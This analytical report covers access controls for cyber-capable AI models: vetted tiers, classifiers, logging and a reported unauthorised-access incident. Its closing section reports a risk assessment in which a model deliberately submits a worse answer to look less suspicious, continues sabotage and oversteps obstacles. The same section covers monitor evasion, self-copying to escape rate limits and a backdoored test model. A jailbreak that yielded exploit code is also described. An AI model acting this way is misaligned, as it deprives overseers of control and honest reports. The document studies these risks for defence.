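OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks before it set out its access rules in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (7 May 2026). Anybody could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Defenders whom OpenAI had verified through Trusted Access for Cyber met fewer refusals when they analysed malware or tested patches. Only a limited group of defenders responsible for critical infrastructure received GPT-5.5-Cyber, which they could use for authorised attacks on their own systems.

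OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. Defenders who were left out therefore lost less than they did with Anthropic. Organisations that OpenAI did not approve could still use GPT-5.5, with some requests blocked. In April, organisations outside Project Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview at all.

In August OpenAI reorganised its scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue, which reduces the restrictions on its general models. Red adds models trained specially for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from the company's own test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, so Blue helped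 very little with this kind of work. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95%. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading developers' models.

OpenAI justified the programme as "democratizing access" for defenders, but it has kept tighter control of its newer models. Under the rules in force at the end of November, individuals and organisations can apply for Blue access, but only organisations can apply for Red. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for users with only Blue access, and even Red members need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI considers the risks and the applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last factor resembles Anthropic's preference for organisations that protect many others. A contract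 or purchase does not guarantee approval.

Google also limited its release of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, offering it in July to governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) notes that Google published neither prices nor selection criteria. Google later opened the Fairwind Program, which its *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* says gives a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security companies access to a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber.

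Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* names governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services as examples of priority defenders. Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct, and members may give the model only to their own security teams. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, so existing customers have a practical advantage. Of the three developers, Anthropic now publishes the most detailed admission requirements, although it published almost none at first.

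### Small operators, volunteers and most countries

A municipal water utility outside Project Glasswing could not apply to use Mythos directly until October. The public version of the model, Claude Fable 5, arrived in June but was little help with security work. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative at launch, so Fable 5 would also refuse some legitimate requests.

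The best reply to this complaint is that a small utility may not need the model. It seldom writes the software it runs and usually cannot fix it, so it depends on its suppliers' patches with or without the model. Giving every utility access would also create many more places where the model could leak, and many utilities would have no staff free to use it.

This works less well for weaknesses in the utility's own systems, such as a badly configured network, and it does nothing for a utility that lacks the staff to install patches. Anthropic acknowledged the second problem in October, when it wrote in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026) that defenders of critical infrastructure and open-source software faced severe shortages of resources. Its new Critical Infrastructure Defense Program offers models, on-site engineers and threat research to the people protecting the equipment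 that runs power grids, water systems and transport. A small operator would probably benefit more from an engineer than from access to a model. But this help arrived six months after the large technology companies got the model.

Volunteer maintainers did better, at least formally. They could apply for access from the first day. In April Anthropic donated $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In August it added a $35 million fund for organisations that help maintainers, and in October it launched OSS Scanner, which offers projects free regular scans with its strongest models. OpenAI gives selected maintainers credits and conditional access to its own security tool through Codex for Open Source.

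By August Anthropic had pledged up to $139 million through Project Glasswing and the new fund, all of it in credits except for $4 million in cash donations, about 3% of the total. Credits can pay for a model to find flaws and write patches, both of which the fund covers, but they can't pay a volunteer to take a week off work to review the results. They also cost Anthropic less than their face value if it charges more for the model than it spends on running it.

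The geographic spread is harder to defend, because the June group came from more than 15 of the world's nearly 200 countries. Repairs to shared software such as Linux also protect users in the other countries, but they don't fix flaws in a national tax system or a regional bank's payment software, which nobody abroad maintains. Anthropic promised in June to reach many more countries, and by October it was working with the US government to make more foreign organisations eligible for the top tier. A foreign power company's access therefore depends partly on the US government's opinion of it.

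### CISA's late access

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the US agency that helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants. Two weeks after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA did not have Mythos Preview, although other parts of the government did. The National Security Agency, which does both electronic spying and defence, was using the model. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing it, and the Treasury was negotiating for access.

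On its face, leaving out CISA is a serious selection failure. Security teams at infrastructure companies have often relied on it to share threat intelligence and help them decide what to fix first. A programme that looks for the owners of important code can miss an organisation whose main value is in coordinating others.

It is much less clear that Anthropic was to blame for CISA's lack of access. The company had briefed CISA on the model's capabilities, and neither would comment on the reason. The National Security Agency had the model even though its parent department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", so a quarrel with the government did not automatically keep an agency out. CISA had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, and Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the president's next budget proposed cutting as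 many as 766 more full-time posts. CISA's acting director told Congress that the agency's resources were more limited than he would like. Axios could not establish whether this turmoil had delayed CISA's access.

In June, officials discussed using CISA to coordinate Mythos scans of federal agencies' networks, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a week after about 10 June that CISA had full access by that date, two months after the launch partners. CISA still had no clear guidance from the White House. Approval alone would therefore not have achieved much in April, because CISA also needed staff and a decision about what to scan, which Anthropic could not supply.

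### Commercial advantage and private power

Early access is also worth money. In April CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks received a model that many of their competitors could not buy. Axios describes access to models as a new source of competitive advantage in an industry that used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. In June it said to watch for approved companies pulling ahead, so this remains a plausible risk more than a measured effect.

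The risk grows when several developers trust the same companies. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists the firms that can build its restricted models into their products and services. They include large consultancies such as Accenture, KPMG and PwC, as well as CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which were also launch partners of Project Glasswing. The approved firms' customers benefit from the models but don't get access themselves.

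Anthropic has a similar rule for security firms. A firm in the Cyber Verification Program needs separate approval before it can use the models on behalf of customers, who receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. This prevents customers from misusing the model, and it gets help to organisations with no security team. A small hospital may therefore have to buy its protection from one of a few approved suppliers. A new security company is in a worse position, since it competes with those suppliers and may need the model to catch up.

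Selective access also benefits developers. Axios points out that it lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from dangerous capabilities while keeping them away from criminals. This does not make the selection dishonest, but a developer deciding between two applicants may find it hard to ignore that one is a large customer. Published criteria reduce that problem because applicants can at least see what they must prove. The October programme is a clear improvement on April in this respect, especially for Defense Access, but the review for the top tier is confidential and has no deadline.

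The deeper objection is that no public body gave Anthropic the job of deciding whose systems to protect first. Somebody had to choose quickly, and only Anthropic, which had built the model, could give access to it. That justifies an improvised list in April better than a permanent system. Anthropic seemed to recognise this at the time, suggesting that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be the best home for such work. Six months later it had brought in the US government, but only for the top tier. This adds a public authority to the decision, but one that answers to American voters, while the systems serve people all over the world.

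## How do the controls differ from those of a public release?

A penetration tester and a criminal might both ask a model for an exploit for a flaw in a hospital's payroll software, and the wording would not show which of them has the hospital's permission. Anthropic says the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A developer can deal with this by checking people before giving them access and then allowing them to do dangerous work, or it can let in nearly anyone and block dangerous work for everybody, including the honest tester.

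A limited release relies mainly on checking who gets access, rather than on blocking requests as a general release does. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same model, so if a partner can do more with Mythos than a member of the public can with Fable, the controls account for the difference.

### Watching partners without blocking them

In April Anthropic monitored partners' use of Mythos Preview with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it works. The probes looked for three categories of use. Prohibited use, such as developing a computer worm, almost never has a harmless purpose. High-risk dual use, such as writing exploits, is sometimes legitimate but could do significant harm in an attack. Ordinary dual use, such as looking for vulnerabilities, is usually harmless but could do some harm.

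The probes raised alerts but did not block anything. Anthropic reasoned that the release was small and targeted enough to let trusted defenders work without interruption. The terms limited partners to cybersecurity, and Anthropic's general usage policy still applied, so a partner that built a worm would have broken the rules. But Anthropic would have learned of it from an alert, possibly after the worm was built.

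Alerts work best for prohibited use, where almost any alert justifies a phone call. They are much less informative about exploits. A security team that writes exploits to test its own systems could trigger the high-risk detector constantly, and alerts from a dishonest employee on that team would look much the same.

For future general-release models, Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses and, in many or most cases, high-risk dual uses. It has since added some blocking to the limited release too. Anthropic permits different uses at different tiers of its Cyber Verification Program, which has included Mythos models since October. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking whether a reported flaw is real, but developing exploits requires at least Red Team Access.

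The programme loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the restrictions on dangerous biology still apply to approved users. No tier allows extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage or the mass destruction of data or devices. Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers may block some permitted work by mistake.

This is a change from April, when Anthropic monitored about 50 hand-picked organisations without blocking their use of the model. Once any verified security professional could apply, Anthropic went back to blocking work that each group did not need.

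### What the public version blocks

Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories. The classifiers should block all prohibited uses, which include writing ransomware, hiding from security software and sabotaging power or water systems. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly do some of these things, but thinks that prohibited uses as a whole help attackers far more. The classifiers should also block high-risk dual use, including exploit writing, penetration testing and security assessments of industrial control systems. Anthropic expects to keep blocking these until it can better limit them to people it knows are acting in good faith.

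Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic intends to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them. Benign use, which should get through, covers fixing known flaws, analysing logs, installing patches and taking malware apart to see how it works.

Anthropic's rule on vulnerability finding is the hardest of the controls to apply. The company wants to block searches for flaws that other widely available models could not find, and allow the rest. But nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until it has been found, so the classifier has to estimate this from the request and the model's work so far. Which searches should be blocked also changes as other models improve. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1, released on 31 August, allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source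 code but otherwise blocks the same potentially risky exchanges.

SC Media describes screening in two stages. The first checks the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and the second applies another classifier. When a request triggers the safeguards, a weaker Opus model responds instead and the user gets a notice. By August, Anthropic was sending blocked biology requests to Opus 5 instead of the older Opus 4.8.

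The classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless, because a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this the "safety margin". Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing this would frustrate users.

A classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that people send Fable a million requests about security and code, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones would stop 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, or roughly 500 harmless requests for each harmful one. Tightening it to catch the last harmful request could wrongly block many thousands more. A developer that has already checked its users can use a much looser filter, because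 it expects few attackers among them.

Fable 5's blocks did well in the tests published at launch. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic tested the model on offensive tasks with the classifiers set to block outright rather than hand over to a weaker model, and that it made no progress on any of them. That test did not include attempts to get round the safeguards. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards, and Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single requests. This result does not show how the model would hold up against a patient expert, because a developer can prepare for public techniques in advance and single requests leave out long conversations.

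Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government then imposed the export controls that took both models offline. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

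Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the finding while its two best models were off sale. But others can easily repeat the comparison, and Anthropic says testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed its safeguards were extremely strong. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but causes more false alarms in routine coding and debugging.

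The episode led Anthropic to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 whatever its other scores.

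Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. This scoring sensibly avoids overreaction to trivial bypasses, but the result depends on which tools the assessor counts as available, and a developer will usually want to count more tools, since that lowers the score.

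### One request by four routes

Suppose a security engineer at a water company reads about a newly published flaw in the company's remote-access software. A patch exists, but installing it means taking the system offline for a night. The engineer wants a working exploit to test whether the company's set-up is vulnerable.

If the company had been a partner in April, Mythos Preview could have written the exploit, and a probe would probably have flagged the exchange as high-risk dual use without stopping it. Under the October rules, what the model can help with depends on the company's access tier. Defense Access covers checking whether the flaw is real and how urgent it is, which may be all the engineer needs. Building a full exploit falls under the Red Team tier, so the classifiers may block it for a company with only Defense Access. To get Red Team access, the company would need its own testing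 team. Without one, it would have to hire an approved firm.

Another route is a security product that runs the model in the background. In Claude Security, which has used Mythos 5 since August, the engineer picks the code to scan. According to Anthropic, the product returns each flaw with a category, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested patch. The engineer has nowhere to type a request for an exploit. A person must approve each patch before it goes in, and an engineer who wants a model's help to apply it has to use one the company already has. Anthropic and its partners also check that the model stays within its task.

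Claude Security does not give the engineer what they asked for. It could provide something better if the company owned the code, but the company probably doesn't, because a supplier wrote the remote-access software. Claude Security is for scanning a customer's own code, so it is more useful to the supplier. Some risk also remains, because a detailed description of a flaw is useful to a skilled attacker even without an exploit.

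With Claude Fable 5, the classifiers should block the request and pass it to an Opus model, which has its own cybersecurity safeguards. The engineer can still ask Fable to explain the flaw, plan the patch and search the company's logs for signs of a break-in, all of which Anthropic classes as benign. A criminal who sent the same request would also be refused, and would have little use for help with patching.

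The last route is a model with downloadable weights. Nobody checks the engineer's identity or purpose, and users can retrain the model to remove any refusals its developer trained into it. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model of this kind, was among the eight models that reproduced the exploit from the Amazon report. When an exploit is that easy, Fable's block inconveniences the engineer but doesn't stop a criminal, who can use a downloadable model instead. The block matters for difficult exploits that no downloadable model can yet write.

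The table compares the four routes under the rules in force in early December 2026.

| | Approved partner | Background product | General release (Claude Fable) | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is identified | The organisation and its approved users, or a verified individual | The customer or the security company that built the product | An account holder, without special vetting | Nobody |
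| What is logged | Requests and answers, for at least 30 days by default | Requests and answers, for at least 30 days by default | Requests and answers, for at least 30 days by default | Nothing that the developer can see |
| What is blocked | Work outside the tier, and uses banned in every tier | Anything except the product's defined task | Prohibited and high-risk uses, and many low-risk ones | Only what the model itself refuses, which users can change |
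| What can be revoked | A user, a tier or the whole organisation | The product's approval or the customer's access | An account, or the model for everybody | Nothing |

Anthropic applies the same logging default to every Mythos and Fable model, so logging hardly differs between the limited and the general release. The versions differ mainly in whom Anthropic checks and what it blocks.

Revocation is also less precise than the table suggests. The June export controls required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Even the vetted partners lost Mythos 5, because Anthropic knew which company held each account but not which of that company's employees it could legally serve. Only a set of US organisations had the model back by the end of the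 month.

### What the supporting controls guard against

Data retention guards against misuse that is apparent only across many requests. An espionage campaign may consist of hundreds of ordinary-looking tasks spread over many sessions and accounts, and a classifier that checks each request alone and then discards it can miss the pattern. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* therefore requires the company to keep requests and answers for 30 days on every platform that offers a Mythos-class model. Anthropic staff cannot read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in cases such as an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

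This caused trouble for banks, hospitals and law firms that had used Claude with no data retained. Anthropic gave some of them a temporary exemption, including for approved work in the Cyber Verification Program. Its longer-term solution is a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that Anthropic's automated systems will still look for patterns of misuse, but alerts will go to the customer, whose staff can investigate without any Anthropic employee seeing the data.

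Alerting the customer works well when an outsider has stolen a login, since the customer wants to know. It works less well when the problem is inside the customer's organization, because the person who receives the alert might be a dishonest security manager. The exemption leaves a larger gap while it lasts. Anthropic's *Covered Models* confirms that real-time classifiers still run, but nobody keeps a record that would reveal a slow campaign.

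Short-lived keys limit the damage from theft. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use the model, and anybody who copies it can usually use the model too. If members replace their keys every seven days, a key stolen at a random moment works for another three and a half days on average. That is better than a key that works for years, but it is still a long time, since Mythos Preview built one of its more complicated Linux exploits in under a day in Anthropic's April tests.

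Anthropic now has stricter rules for the higher tiers. Organisations that use its developer console for Red Team or Specialized Access must switch off API keys entirely, and the same rule will soon apply to Defense Access. Anthropic recommends that their programs use temporary credentials, which the customer's own infrastructure issues after confirming each program's identity. Phishing-resistant authentication gives people's logins similar protection, since a stolen password is not enough to log in.

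For Red Team and Specialized Access, members must also use accounts on their company's domain and devices the company controls. This makes it harder for an employee to use the model from an infected home computer or keep an account after leaving. Specialized Access also requires single sign-on, which lets the company cut off all of a person's access at once.

Limits on outgoing network traffic restrict which outside systems the testers' machines can reach. They make it harder to send an exploit out of the company and can also confine the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a British government test in which Mythos 5, running without cyber safeguards, took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

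Background checks are the main protection against hiring the wrong person. They can reveal a conviction or a false employment history, but they won't identify someone who is about to do something wrong for the first time. The two higher tiers cap the number of users, including all administrators, which limits how many people the company has to trust. If an organisation exceeds the cap in the developer console, all of its workspaces lose access until the number comes down. Only members of the team named in the application can join.

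The limits on serving customers stop an approved organisation from becoming an unofficial reseller. A security firm may do the work for customers itself. With separate approval, it may also build a product whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic is not yet accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model freely, and an organisation that serves customers without permission can be removed.

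The effect of these duties depends on whether anyone checks compliance. Anthropic's software enforces some of them, such as the user caps and the rules on keys. For others, including background checks and controlled devices, an organisation only has to attest that it complies. A large bank with regular audits probably does comply, but a small testing firm under pressure to start work might attest before it has bought the managed laptops.

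### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

The first known failure of access control came on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April. Bloomberg relied on one anonymous source and documentation it had seen. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

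One member of the group reportedly worked for an outside contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used that person's credentials and information from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train AI, to work out where the model was. According to the source, the group used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity, because it did not want Anthropic to notice. The source also said the group could access other unreleased Anthropic models.

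Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The company does not appear to have published the outcome, so it remains uncertain how many people got in, what they did and when they lost access. Nobody has publicly linked the group to an attack.

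If Bloomberg's account is right, the group kept its access for two weeks without Anthropic stopping it. Detectors that look for worms and exploits would not have caught the group, because it wasn't asking for them. Catching it would have required monitoring that checks whether the person using an account behaves like its owner. The detectors may still have helped, since the group seems to have avoided dangerous requests for fear of being detected.

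The group gained access through a company that tests models, which needs access to find problems before release, and not through Apple, JPMorganChase or any of the other partners that Anthropic had carefully chosen. A developer therefore needs to vet its contractors strictly, as well as its partners.

In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, says that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concludes that China must have the model, but that doesn't follow. The forum group had help from somebody with legitimate credentials, and no evidence has emerged that a foreign government had the same help. But a spy agency would keep its access secret, so the lack of reports is only mildly reassuring.

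### Where a limited release is weakest

Lindner is right that the number of people with access matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a one in 10,000 chance each month of misusing the model or losing control of their login. With 100 people at each of 50 partners, the chance of at least one incident in a month is about 39%. Capping each partner at 25 people reduces it to about 12%, but expanding to 200 partners under the same cap brings the total back to 5,000 people and the chance back to 39%. User caps therefore help, but a programme that keeps growing also needs to reduce the risk per person.

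Anthropic reports that some attempts to misuse its models have involved logins stolen from business customers, which are hard to spot without monitoring over time. Fable still blocks exploits when a criminal uses a stolen login, but with a stolen Red Team login the criminal can get the model to write them, at least until Anthropic or the customer notices. A stolen Red Team login therefore resembles the worst kind of jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour at once. Anthropic knew of no such jailbreak for Fable 5 at the end of June.

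Misuse by insiders is even harder to detect because it looks like their normal work. A penetration tester may send very similar requests when building an exploit for a client and when building one for a criminal. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that the system's owner has approved each test, but it asks testing firms mainly for proof of their credentials. In both cases, the model and its classifiers mostly receive only a target and a request, so they cannot verify the owner's approval.

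Partners can also reach the models through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and each platform needs its own version of the controls. On Google's platform, for example, a member of the Cyber Verification Program must turn on data sharing with Anthropic separately for each model and location. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, cannot yet support human review of safety alerts, which the programme normally requires. For now, Anthropic therefore offers the programme on Bedrock only to organisations with an exemption from data retention, whose requests leave the shortest record.

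Lists of unpatched flaws may be the most dangerous information to leak, and restrictions on the model do not protect them. By 22 May Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, of which 75 had a patch. It had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported. That left 1,282 serious flaws without a known patch, although maintainers may have quietly fixed some of them. Its partners had found more than 10,000 in their own systems, an unknown number of which were still unfixed.

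A thief with such a list would not need Mythos, since ordinary hackers or weaker models could write many of the exploits. Many people also handle the lists. Six outside security firms were helping Anthropic check the open-source findings, and the maintainers who receive the reports include volunteers with no security budget. Anthropic withholds technical details until users have had time to install the patches, which keeps the information from the public but not from somebody who breaks into a maintainer's email. Anthropic can close a stolen account as soon as it discovers the theft, but a stolen list stays useful until maintainers have fixed every flaw on it and their users have installed the fixes.

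## What does the risk report assess, and what does it leave out?

The *Alignment Risk Update* assesses the risk that Mythos Preview does something harmful that nobody asked for. Anthropic judged this risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, meaning the one that behaves most as its developers intend. Anthropic's controls on partners exist mainly for a different risk, that people use the model to do harm. The company restricted access because of the danger of cyberattacks. The report does little to explain that decision, since almost all of its analysis concerns what the model might do inside Anthropic.

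### The scenario and the method

Anthropic considers an organisation that relies heavily on an AI model, for instance to write much of its important code. The model could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later disaster more likely. If it falsified the results of a safety experiment, it would cause no immediate harm, but the company might later trust a more powerful model that it shouldn't. The update concentrates on actions that could greatly raise the chance of a global catastrophe, for example by half, from 2% to 3%.

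The risk report can cover a model's action even if the action wasn't meant to cause a disaster. For example, it would cover a model that switched off a security check to finish a job and left the company exposed, because that is clearly wrong whatever the purpose. The report leaves out honest mistakes and intentional misuse by people.

For any of this to cause harm, the model must attempt something harmful and the attempt must succeed. Anthropic uses evidence about the model's alignment to judge how likely an attempt is, and looks at its own monitoring and security to judge how likely an attempt is to succeed. It then applies both judgements to six pathways to harm and reaches an overall verdict.

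Anthropic states its conclusions in words such as "moderate confidence", not as probabilities. That is honest, since nobody knows how to calculate the probabilities, but it makes the conclusions hard to use. A reader cannot tell whether a risk that is "higher than for previous models" is 10% higher or ten times higher.

### Would the model attempt harm?

Part of the evidence is experience with earlier models. They were poor at keeping secrets and people used them heavily, so somebody would probably have noticed if one had been pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic gives this argument less weight than it used to, because Mythos Preview is a bigger jump in ability than previous releases.

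Anthropic also looked for training tasks that might teach the model to seek power. It had an early version of Mythos Preview grade the tasks for this problem on a scale up to 100, and none scored above 18. Staff checked every task that scored above 5, along with the few the model had failed to grade, and found nothing worrying. The obvious weakness is that the model was grading its own training tasks and could have hidden a bad one from staff by scoring it 5 or lower.

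A model may also recognise a behavioural test and behave better than usual. To address this, Anthropic relies mainly on records of real work by its own staff. It also reran some tests while suppressing the model's internal signals that it was being tested. This made the model modestly more willing to go along with harmful instructions, but had a limited effect on deception and power-seeking.

A model with hidden goals would also need to be good at hiding them. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, earlier Claude models almost never succeeded when they wrote out long reasoning. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. In another test, Anthropic gave models a password to protect while a second AI tried to extract it. No recent Claude model could reliably keep the secret over long conversations.

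These results are reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Anthropic thinks it did, but reports one exception from a test of AI research skills, where Mythos Preview had several suspiciously good answers to choose from and deliberately submitted a worse one to look less suspicious.

Anthropic's auditors also have a known weakness. To test them, the company trained a model that put bugs in code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this behaviour, although Anthropic's monitoring tools caught it. The auditors had caught the misbehaving models in earlier exercises, so they seem to be better at finding consistent bad behaviour than behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions.

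The assessment found that when something blocks Mythos Preview from finishing a task, the model occasionally ignores its instructions and gets around the obstacle in ways that could do damage. It twice deleted large numbers of jobs from Anthropic's computing cluster by accident. When an outside partner gave an early version AI research that already contained small acts of sabotage, that version was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage.

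When the model breaks rules, it usually does so openly. Anthropic's monitoring found dishonesty about such actions, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in fewer than one in 500,000 responses. A long job can involve hundreds of responses. If the concealment occurred at random, at most about one in 2,500 jobs with 200 responses would include it. These figures cover only what the monitoring detected, and successful concealment is hard to detect.

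All the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model. Anthropic then added training tasks that penalised this kind of behaviour. It has no evidence that a hidden goal caused the incidents, and it concludes with moderate confidence that Mythos Preview would not attempt any of the six pathways.

### Would an attempt succeed?

Inside Anthropic, another Claude model reads records of most of the work that Mythos Preview does as an agent (carrying out tasks by itself) and flags suspicious cases. Researchers review about 50 of these each week. Because this monitoring happens after the work is done, it protects much better against harm that staff can undo, such as bad code, than against harm they can't.

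Anthropic knew of gaps in this monitoring when it published the update. It thinks the model was unlikely to exploit them, because the model lacked information about them and could not practise against the monitors. Anthropic acknowledges that this defence therefore depends largely on secrecy. The defence would work less well if somebody with inside knowledge had tampered with the model's training data.

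Anthropic also argues that a misbehaving model would probably give the monitors more than one chance to catch it. If the model has *n* good opportunities to attack and takes each with probability *p*, the chance of exactly one attack is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1), which is highest when *p* is 1/*n*. With many opportunities, that maximum is about 37%, so there is at least about a 63% chance that the model never attacks or attacks more than once.

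The arithmetic is right but less comforting than it looks, because 37 of those 63 percentage points are cases where the model never attacks. In about 58% of the cases where it does attack, it attacks only once, and that share would be higher if it attacked more rarely. So the argument holds for a model that misbehaves often, but not for one that misbehaves very rarely.

Anthropic says its security programme protects the model's weights against criminals and most other attackers outside governments. It does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders, or states with new zero-day attacks. This limit is significant because Anthropic was withholding the model for its skill at finding zero-days, and a state that stole the weights could use it without any of the controls on partners.

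### The six pathways

Each pathway is a step that could make a catastrophe more likely, but is not itself a catastrophe. For each pathway, Anthropic lists the factors that make major harm unlikely and rates them individually as "weak" or "moderate".

| Pathway | Reasons the model probably won't attempt it | Reasons an attempt would probably fail or do limited harm |
|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research slightly badly, over and over, on purpose | No sign of such intent (moderate); training rewards good performance on similar tasks (weak) | Staff check its work (moderate); monitoring (weak) |
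| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | No sign of such intent (moderate) | Monitoring (moderate); staff do not rely too much on any one result (weak) |
| Hiding weaknesses in code for later models to use | No sign of such intent (moderate) | Monitoring and code review (moderate); other security tools (moderate) |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | No sign of such intent (moderate) | Data checks and monitoring (weak); better checks in future (weak) |
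| Copying a model's weights to an outside server and running it there | No sign of such intent (moderate) | An escaped copy could do limited harm (moderate); monitoring (weak); security around the weights (weak) |
| Running an unauthorised copy of itself inside Anthropic | Little sign that it would start one (weak); no sign that it would use one for harm (moderate) | Monitoring (weak); staff watch the use of computing power (weak) |

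Anthropic rates 11 of the 21 factors moderate and ten weak. It rates none strong.

The last pathway has the weakest ratings, and it resembles a known problem with the model's behavior. If Mythos Preview kept hitting a limit on how many requests it could send during a long job, it could start another copy of itself outside the normal controls and leave it running unmonitored for weeks.

Anthropic found no goals that would lead the model to seek power in this way. But it rates this factor as only weak, because it thinks the model could plausibly start a copy of itself just to get around a permission or a rate limit. It has more confidence, rated moderate, that such a copy would not go on to do harm, since a copy made to finish a job would have no reason to sabotage anything.

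Monitoring is a weak factor here because a single success could be serious. However, a copy that runs for a long time would also have to evade any new safeguards Anthropic introduces in the meantime. The last factor is that chips able to run such a model are extremely valuable, and many people at Anthropic might notice unauthorized use. This factor is also weak, perhaps because it depends on someone being curious enough to look into it when they are busy.

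Anthropic does not explain how three weak factors and one moderate one add up to a very low risk. They can if they fail independently. For example, four hypothetical safeguards that each stop half of all attempts would together let through only one in 16. But if all four fail in the same circumstances, they would let through half. Anthropic's case for each of the six pathways relies partly on its finding that the model has no harmful goals, so an error in that finding would weaken all six cases.

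### How a better-behaved model can carry more risk

Anthropic compares Mythos Preview to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger overall because they hire the guide for harder climbs in more dangerous places. Anthropic similarly uses Mythos Preview for more work than earlier models, with more access and less supervision. The model is also better at getting around restrictions when it does misbehave.

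As an invented example, suppose an older model does 1,000 jobs a month and acts recklessly in one of them, and each reckless act causes one unit of damage. The expected damage is one unit a month. A newer model acts recklessly one-tenth as often, but it does five times as many jobs and each reckless act causes five times as much damage. The expected damage rises to 2.5 units a month (5,000 × 1/10,000 × 5).

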